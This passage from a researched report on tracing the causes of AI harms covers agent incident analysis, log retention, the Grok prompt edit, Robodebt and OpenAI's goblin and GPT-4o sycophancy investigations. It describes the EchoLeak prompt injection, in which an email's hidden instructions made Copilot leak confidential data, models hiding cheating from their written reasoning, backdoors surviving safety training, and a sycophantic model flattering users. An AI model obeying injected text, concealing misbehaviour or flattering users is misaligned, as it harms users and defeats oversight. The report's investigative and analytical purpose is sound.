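Four people tried an early draft of PHASE, and their comments led to clearer wording. Rismani and colleagues also taught it in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presented it at workshops and tutorials, including one at Stanford University. They report that this feedback helped them improve the guide. They did not measure whether people who used PHASE found more hazards or traced harms more accurately than people who did not.

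The evidence from working practitioners is about their opinions. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) examined what machine learning practitioners in industry thought of STPA and an older method that analyses how each part might fail. The PHASE guide reports that practitioners particularly valued STPA for starting with harms and for mapping complicated systems. We can therefore expect them to try it, but their approval doesn't show that they would reach correct conclusions with it.

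The analysis seems difficult to do well. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not getting the expected results. The auditors compared the work with a 2025 standard from the engineering body SAE, which specifies what an analysis must contain to count as STPA. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the full method was so complex that researchers asked participants only to map the system, then later used the maps for a complete analysis.

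Time is less of an obstacle than skill. For another PHASE case study, on software that generates images from text, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three diagrams, far less time than it takes to retrain a large model. But the result depends on what the analyst includes. The diagram of the sepsis system in clinical use omits nurses and parents for simplicity, so an analyst could not use it to discover that a nurse had noticed a symptom and had no way to report it. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback does not suit people who make decisions together.

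### Matching causes of agent accidents to evidence

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, email accounts and payment services. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation to sort the causes of incidents involving agents into three kinds.

**System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its users and tools.

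Contextual factors come from the particular situation. The user's request may be vague, a tool may be out of date, or a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

**Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent carries out the task. It may overlook information, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

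Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but contextual and system factors give rise to them. If an agent obeys a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger, the visible cognitive error is that it treated the page's text as an instruction. The attacker's text is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that failed to filter it is a system factor.

Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of factor to the records that could reveal it. They group the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

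| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | | |
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | | |
| User prompts and outside material, such as web pages | | Yes | |
| The model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **System documentation and access** | | | |
| Documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
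| Exact version and settings, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Tool information** | | | |
| Tool versions, permissions, stored data and errors | | Yes | |

Access to the model and its exact settings helps mainly because it lets investigators rerun the incident. Apart from a rerun, only the logs of what the model wrote and did can confirm a cognitive error. If a company keeps excellent technical documentation but deletes its logs, investigators may learn how the agent worked without finding out what it did.

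The model's written reasoning may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. They also cite research in which training a model not to write about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions and, where possible, against a rerun.

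Ezell and colleagues applied their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor of each kind: weak filtering, a malicious email in the inbox, and the model's failure to tell the email's commands from the user's. They could not determine whether the model had missed the difference or recognised it and complied anyway, or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. To do so, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix.

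### Records that disappear

Logs are useful only if they still exist when an investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored no such data unless the law required it.

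A default log retention period of thirty days may be long enough to investigate a failed payment, which the customer is likely to notice quickly, but it is much too short for a biased hiring agent. A rejected applicant might start to suspect discrimination only after several months and many rejections, by which time the logs from the first rejections would be gone.

Automatic monitoring would help if it detected incidents early enough for companies to save the evidence. However, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that no near-miss reporting system for AI is widely used, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect such reports.

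Urgent repairs can also destroy evidence. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) describe how engineers act quickly to limit the damage when an online service fails and fix the cause later. This is sensible for users, but restarting a program or restoring an old version can erase the state that caused the failure unless someone copies it first.

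Keeping all logs forever is also a poor solution, because they contain private conversations and confidential business data. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a fixed period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also allow longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

### Version histories and component inventories

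A version history, or change log, lists each version of a system and what changed from the one before. Ezell and colleagues want it to cover the data, feedback and training methods behind each new model, as well as changes to scaffolding and other components. If complaints begin on a Tuesday and the only change that week was a new system prompt on Monday, the investigator would suspect the prompt, and could restore the old one in a test copy to see whether the problem stops.

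A component inventory, or "bill of materials", lists what went into a system. Software companies already use one to find every product that contains a faulty piece of code. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets, licences and evaluation results. If two datasets create a backdoor only in combination, as in the earlier example, a complete inventory would at least show which models had used both.

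*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines how much of this information is public for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. From records for 2,942,466 models, the researchers selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used a program to build an inventory for each from its published information. Every inventory contained all the required fields, but those fields cover only the minimum structure needed to identify a model. Meaningful descriptions of the models were often missing or thin, as was information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact.

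Commercial agents are not much better documented in public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an investigator who obtained every record from the company selling an agent might still need the model provider's.

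Both studies measured public information, and a company may hold much fuller records internally. Their results therefore show how little an outsider can trace without help, but not how often a cooperative company could complete the trace.

Even a complete inventory may not identify an actor. It can show that a model used a certain dataset, but not who chose the dataset, who objected or who approved it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving this organisational context too, including records of design changes after release, known risks and how decisions were approved. Some newer tools make technical records harder to alter. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe, creates a digitally signed inventory during training, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory after an accident.

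### A prompt edit and a government decision

Two well-known cases illustrate how much the choice of investigator matters. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in the system prompt, citing xAI's own statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

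In that statement, xAI gave the approximate time of the edit, called it unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed the company's review process. It did not disclose who made the edit, that person's job or their motive. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible but does not prove it. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up round-the-clock monitoring.

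This harm has been traced to a stage (operation) and a task (editing the prompt), but not to an actor. xAI presumably had access to its own edit records and staff, but it investigated itself and decided what to publish. Although outsiders could read the prompts it released afterwards, they could not check its account of who had been able to make the change.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simpler technology, with no machine learning, and did far more harm. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used an automated system to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits.

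Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total. Averaging that over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The person correctly reported earning nothing while unemployed, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 each time. The fault was the decision to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, not the arithmetic.

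A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It traced the decision to the people who had prepared and approved it. In late 2014, government lawyers had advised that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law. An early briefing for the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, mentioned that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet said that no change was needed. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejected. The commission also found that the head of the department running the scheme knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and it did not accept her explanation that this was an oversight.

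In Leveson's terms, cabinet was a controller with a wrong process model when it approved the scheme, because the legal warning never reached it. No test of the software could have revealed this. The commission needed the drafts, emails and legal advice, which still existed eight years later, and witnesses who could explain why the wording had changed.

A commission with the same powers might have identified who edited Grok's prompt. But those powers would not have been enough to explain a fault in a language model's training, because documents alone cannot show which training examples caused a behaviour. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies prepare secure ways for investigators to examine a model and its code, on company premises if necessary. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to use that access. US investigators could also demand records after the Uber crash, but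 most AI incidents lead to no comparable inquiry.

### Where to stop looking

Every cause of an accident has earlier causes. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Kroll and colleagues ask why the launch went ahead when some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that the organisation had gradually come to accept signs of danger as normal. One could go on to ask which political and economic pressures had shaped the organisation. Investigators who name the seal as the "root cause" have chosen to stop there, and Leveson objects that such choices are arbitrary.

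Two accounts of the same incident can both be true and still blame different people, depending on where the investigator stops looking for causes. An investigator who stops at the Grok prompt edit will blame the person who made it. One who goes on to ask why one person could bypass review will look to the managers responsible for the review process.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that accident investigators tend to stop looking for causes when they reach a familiar explanation, find something they know how to fix, or run out of information. The last is particularly worrying for AI. A hospital that cannot see a vendor's training data can still interview its own doctor, so it may conclude that the doctor caused the harm because the doctor's part is the easiest to examine.

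Investigators have a better reason to stop looking for causes once they find something that someone can change to make a similar accident less likely. xAI, for example, could strengthen its review process without disclosing who had bypassed it. Ezell and colleagues take a similar approach to classifying a factor that fits two categories, recommending the category that best helps people find a repair. If a badly specified reward signal contributed to an incident, it could be classified as a system factor, because it is part of the training, or as a contextual factor, because it expresses the task.

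This reply is convincing as a guide to prevention, but it still leaves a need for judgement, because one fault can often be repaired at several stages. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) discusses software for self-driving cars that detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The problem could enter when engineers collect the images, prepare them, or choose how to train and evaluate the model, and a company might be able to act at all three points.

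What counts as repairable also depends on who is investigating. A hospital can train its doctors but may be unable to change a vendor's model, while the vendor can do the reverse, so the two could follow the rule and reach different causes. PHASE has the same weakness. Its instructions are to draw the system's boundary around parts that the designers can control and have information about, which may leave out someone who had the power to prevent the harm.

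Investigators can reduce the problem by listing several contributing factors instead of looking for a single root cause. For each factor, they can give the evidence and name the person or organisation able to change it. They can also explain why they went no further, so that readers can see whether the inquiry stopped because it had found a useful repair or because a company would not release its records.

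## Faults that pass through repeated rounds of training and release

AI companies often start training the next version of a model before they have understood a fault in the current one. They also reuse data, reward signals and text written by earlier models, which can pass the fault to the new model. By the time someone finds the cause, a newer model may have the same fault for a different reason.

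OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such investigations, one into a mostly harmless verbal habit and the other into an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and sometimes urge them to act on impulse.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed, and began to find the cause only after GPT-5.4 produced a larger rise a few months later.

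The first clue was that most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from one personality. Users could choose "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

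The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets the researchers examined. That figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how large it was.

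*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an earlier case in which a reward signal surprised OpenAI. A team had trained a language model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, and the model learned to steer every story towards one, whatever the prompt. That habit could be traced to a single reward. The goblin habit was harder to trace, because a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present. The researchers therefore tracked the mentions through training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggested to the researchers that the habit had spread from one condition to the other.

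OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain a goblin, so the model writes about goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

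### Measured links and inferred links

The evidence for this account is stronger at some points than at others.

| Link in the account | Evidence OpenAI reported | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy prompt brought out goblins | Nerdy's share of mentions, and a fall in GPT-5.4's mentions after OpenAI retired the personality | Little |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Scores for responses to the same tasks | Other features of the same responses may have earned the higher scores |
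| The reward taught the model the habit | Mentions rose during training | OpenAI described no comparison run without the reward |
| The habit spread to responses without the prompt | Mentions rose in parallel | Something else in training could have raised both |
| Reused responses passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | Creature words in its fine-tuning data | OpenAI described no comparison run without those examples |

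The first two links rest on direct measurement. The other three are reasonable inferences, because each step makes the next more likely and the timing fits. OpenAI's wording about the spread is suitably cautious. Nobody outside the company can say how many of GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins came from recycled text and how many from rewards in its own training.

Independent experiments make the spread between prompts more plausible, though its extent varied with the training prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how often they did so under that prompt and others. A model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of its responses under that prompt and 39% under the others. When they trained with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the habit mostly stayed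 confined to that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the others. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default one.

How far a fault spreads can depend on what developers taught the model in earlier rounds. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the same habit again under various other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of that drop is unsurprising because the first round had already taught the habit in general. However, the first round of goblin training also reduced the gap for a different habit, sycophancy, from 20.7 points to 7.4. An investigator who repeated the Nerdy training on a fresh model might therefore find that it mentions goblins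 only under the Nerdy prompt, and wrongly conclude that the reward signal did not cause the wider problem.

These models had 4 and 8 billion weights and learned from written examples instead of a reward. The experiments show that OpenAI's explanation could be right, but they can't confirm it for OpenAI's own models.

### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use.

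The two models therefore needed different repairs. Retiring a system prompt removed many of GPT-5.4's goblins, but GPT-5.5 had no such prompt. If OpenAI's account is right, the habit was by then in the weights and the fine-tuning examples, so only further training or a new training run could remove it at its source. An investigator who examined GPT-5.5 alone would have found goblins in its data but might never have learned of the personality that produced them.

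OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company used a quicker remedy there, adding a system prompt instruction that tells the model not to talk about them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the wording, which OpenAI had made public with Codex's code and which also bans mentions of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A patch like this stops the symptom but makes the fault harder to trace, because somebody who read only the patched product's logs would see few goblins and could conclude that training had gone well. OpenAI did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

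The goblins were easy to find because they could be searched for by name. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "risk inheritance" for faults that survive later training or reach a successor model through generated data. It cites research in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and other research in which one model's traits passed to another through text that did not visibly express them. A word filter would not catch such a trait, and it would not have caught Olmo 3's sycophancy either.

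### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI finished releasing a new version on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this version was sycophantic in ways that went beyond flattery, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

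This update went wrong at three stages. Training produced a sycophantic model, testing failed to stop it, and managers decided to release it. Different people did each job, and the evidence about each is different.

OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments independently, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

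Adding a new signal can weaken the effect of an old one even if nobody changes the old one, because the model learns from the combined score. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 4 points more than a flattering one, and the signal from users' thumbs ratings gives the flattering answer 6 points more than the candid one. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point. If it makes up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher by 1 point. The two answers tie at 40%, so training favors the candid answer below that share and the flattering answer above it.

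OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later statement, published within days, added the combined effect of several changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI reached a conclusion closer to the first, finding that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The explanations are compatible, since more weight on one signal leaves less for the others, but they suggest different precautions. If the thumbs signal was the whole problem, OpenAI could have found it by testing that change properly. If the changes interacted, as the data filter and training label did in the earlier hiring example, only a test of the combination could have revealed the fault. OpenAI published no results from retraining the model with each change removed in turn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*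 (2026) points out that even in research settings, it is often unclear whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or an interaction between them makes a model more sycophantic.

Researchers at Meta later tested some of the suspected causes separately on other models and data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. They first found that people in three public datasets of human choices favored the more agreeable response only slightly, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of that preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while people in a dataset designed to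 capture diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of these groups to ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs-up button, so the results support OpenAI's suspicion of user feedback, but they also show that such feedback need not always reward flattery.

Memory is the other factor they could test. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary conversations may well be smaller.

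### Missed warnings and the decision to launch

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

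OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version, known internally as HH, and the company compared their behaviour with that of other users. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return each day. This was weak evidence of quality, because the trial measured much the same thing that the thumbs signal had rewarded. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, a trial that counted approval would show an improvement. The test of the hiring model had the same weakness, because it used records with the same faulty labels as the training data.

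According to OpenAI, some human testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The channel's messages would presumably show which account is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

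The difference affects who made the mistake. If the testers reported only a vague unease, the main failure was in the design of the tests, but if they named the problem, the tests had worked well enough and the failure was the decision to overrule them. In its statement, OpenAI accepts part of the second account. It says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and that this was wrong. It does not name the people who decided. The newspaper names Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as overseeing the update, but does not say who made the final choice.

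A different decision at any of the three steps might have protected users. Without the change in rewards, the model would probably have been less sycophantic. A sycophancy test would have helped only if managers had acted on a bad result, and they may not have, since they were willing to set aside the testers' doubts. If managers had delayed the release, the model would have been just as sycophantic, but most people would never have used it.

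Restoring the old version did not end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, while the company described the restored version as more balanced in its statement. GG could be better than HH and still flatter people. OpenAI has published an explanation of what made HH worse than its predecessor, but little about the sycophancy that both versions shared, and comparing successive versions cannot explain a fault already present in the first.

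### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers at Google described the general problem a decade before either investigation ended. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls it entanglement. A trained model combines its inputs, so adding, removing or altering one input may change the weights that training gives all the others. The same is true of settings, sampling methods and nearly every other choice. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A team that improves one part of a system therefore cannot assume that the other parts will behave as before.

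A correct repair can therefore cause harm if another model already compensates for the fault. Suppose a company's screening model scores applicants from one region 10 points too low. Another team notices and, instead of asking for a repair, builds a second model that adds the missing 10 points. A year later, the screening model's team fixes the original error. The second model still adds 10 points, so these applicants now score 10 points too high. Sculley and colleagues call such arrangements correction cascades and warn that they can reach a deadlock, in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

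An investigator who looks for the most recent change will find the first team's repair. The repair caused the new error under the but-for test, but the team did nothing wrong and may not even have known that the second model existed. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that silently use another model's output, perhaps by reading it from a log file. In that case, the first team's change log would omit the link between the two models even if it accurately recorded every change the team made.

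Under deadline pressure, teams may also test a group of new inputs together, find that the group helps and add all of them, including some that are useless. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem with GPT-4o, because its changes had looked good one at a time. Testing every combination would catch both mistakes but soon becomes impractical. Sculley and colleagues suggest regularly removing one input at a time to find the useless ones, and monitoring a model's predictions for unexpected shifts. They write from practical experience and do not measure how common these problems are.

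A long series of updates raises a similar difficulty for regulators. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) spoke with a UK medical-device regulator, a cyber-security expert and three employees of a device manufacturer. The manufacturer's research director said its regulatory staff always ask whether a change alters the device's intended use. Each of twenty small updates might pass that test. Crabtree and colleagues warn that such updates could together amount to a substantial modification that needed fresh approval, yet no single update would have been the obvious place to stop. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, though some of them deal with such changes in their jobs.

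### Data faults that surface years later

Entanglement makes it hard to tell which change caused a fault. Delay makes this harder, because the people and records that could explain the change may be gone. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and several African countries for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. The interviewees built AI for purposes such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. The study examined data cascades, in which a data problem causes a series of worsening effects later in the pipeline. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

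The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, arose when a model trained on tidy data was used in the physical world. One system for detecting traffic violations failed when wind and rain moved its cameras even slightly. Small specks of dust caused models trained on clean images to miss eye disease. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

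After two or three years, the system's logs may be gone and whoever chose the clean images may work elsewhere. Poor documentation caused cascades for 20.8% of the practitioners, who mostly discovered the resulting errors by chance while looking through individual records. Practitioners usually judged their data by the accuracy of the finished system, which can show that something is wrong but not which dataset is responsible.

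Sambasivan and colleagues believe that early checks could have prevented most cascades. Developers seldom ran these checks, partly because employers and academic journals reward new models more than careful data work. This suggests that a trace may need to go further back than the person who collected a faulty dataset, if managers gave that person neither the time nor a reason to check it. However, the percentages come from practitioners' own accounts, which can include only cascades that somebody noticed. The interviewers did not test whether each practitioner had identified the right cause.

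### Models that change their own future data

In one of these projects, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Rangers disputed its predictions, and the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. Sambasivan and colleagues note that because there were few rangers, wrong predictions could concentrate patrols in some areas and lead to poaching in others.

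Such a model can also spoil the data for its own next version. Suppose two areas, A and B, each contain 100 snares a month. A full-time patrol finds half the snares in an area, and a part-time patrol finds proportionally fewer. Past records show 30 snares in A and 20 in B because rangers used to spend more time in A. A model trained on these records assigns 60% of patrol time to A and 40% to B. The patrols again find 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 snares in A and 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 in B.

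The new records match the prediction exactly, even though the areas are equally dangerous. If the developers retrain the model every month, they will keep collecting data that support the original mistake. An investigator who sees only recent records will find no trace of the old patrol habits that started it. Splitting the patrols equally for one month would expose the error, because rangers would then find 25 snares in each area.

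Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, and they recommend adding some randomness to a model's choices or keeping some data beyond its influence. Both are easier to arrange beforehand than to reconstruct later. They consider hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world, harder to deal with. One program may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so a change to either alters what people click on and what both programs learn. The two systems may belong to different companies. If an error in one investment firm's trading model moves prices, a rival's model will respond to them, and neither firm has the records needed to explain what happened.

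According to OpenAI's explanation, the goblin case was a loop inside one company, so OpenAI could search all the material involved. The thumbs-up votes used in GPT-4o's update, by contrast, came from the public. Those votes could also form a loop if people who dislike flattery use ChatGPT less, so that more of the votes come from people who enjoy it. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

### Repeated releases as experiments

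Repeated training and release makes faults harder to trace, but it also gives investigators a series of versions to compare, which a single release cannot. OpenAI noticed the goblins because mentions of them increased from one model to the next. When it retired the Nerdy personality, mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, which confirmed that the personality had been responsible for many of them.

These comparisons are most informative when little else changes. The GPT-4o rollback removed the whole April update, so it could show that the update was at fault but not which part of it. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before, so even a sharp drop in complaints on Monday could have come from either the rollback or the new prompt. OpenAI was right to put users first, but it could have learned more afterwards by privately testing each version with both the old and new prompts.

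Saved copies from within a training run allow finer comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each main stage of training in three families of open models, with three tests. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had already reached at least 92% of the scores they had after preference tuning. Preference tuning, which many researchers had blamed for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. If GPT-4o developed in a similar way, much of its sycophancy could have predated the thumbs signal, which would fit the report that GG was sycophantic too.

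Blank and colleagues found that preference tuning made Olmo 3 far more likely to abandon correct answers. Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they measured an increase only from 60.5% to 63.8% in an Olmo 3 model of the same size. They used a different test, which challenged answers to mathematical and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful objections. The base model, which had no training as an assistant, gave up correct answers 78.4% of the time on this test, more than any later version. This may reflect erratic answering rather than a tendency to please the user. Researchers can use a series of saved copies to date a change in a test score quite precisely, but they still have to decide whether the test measures the behaviour that did the harm.

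Developers can also organise each round of training so that faults are easier to trace. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that improves small language models after release by collecting their failures and retraining them. In each round it trains the base model on a numbered version of the dataset, instead of training the previous model further. Any fault in the new model must then come from the base model, the current dataset or the training procedure. Restoring an earlier dataset restores the earlier behaviour. The system also tests each candidate on cases that the previous model handled correctly, and rejects it if it does too badly.

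OpenAI adopted some comparable safeguards after the GPT-4o update. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to offer some new versions to volunteers first. Starting with volunteers would limit how many people encounter a fault, but it would not have caught the goblin problem in November, when the fault looked like a small quirk of vocabulary and users were already complaining about something else.

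Starting again from a clean base is practical for small models, but much less so when each round takes weeks on a thousand processors. It also works only if the dataset is clean. Training on a numbered dataset that contains text from an earlier model will reproduce that model's habits every time. To remove the goblin habit this way, OpenAI would have needed fine-tuning data from before the habit began. It first saw a clear pattern after GPT-5.1, but says the habit may have started earlier.

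## Prototypes tested on the public

When OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o on a small share of its users, those people were both test subjects and ordinary customers. In every field test, the developers are still evaluating the system and expect it to fail sometimes, because failures show them what to repair. But the people around it experience those failures as they would in a finished product.

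Testing a prototype on the public makes it hard to trace a harm to a stage of the pipeline, and so do the changes developers make between test runs. The operator who records the system's mistakes often also has to stop them from hurting anyone. Bystanders become part of the trial without agreeing to it or even knowing about it.

It can be unclear whether a prototype counts as deployed. Uber gave members of the public free rides in its self-driving test cars until November 2017, then stopped to concentrate on development. The MIT causal taxonomy counts a system as deployed if end users are using it, so the cars were arguably no longer deployed in March 2018, when one killed a pedestrian on a public road.

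### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an unusually detailed account of that crash. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, note anything unusual and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

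| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
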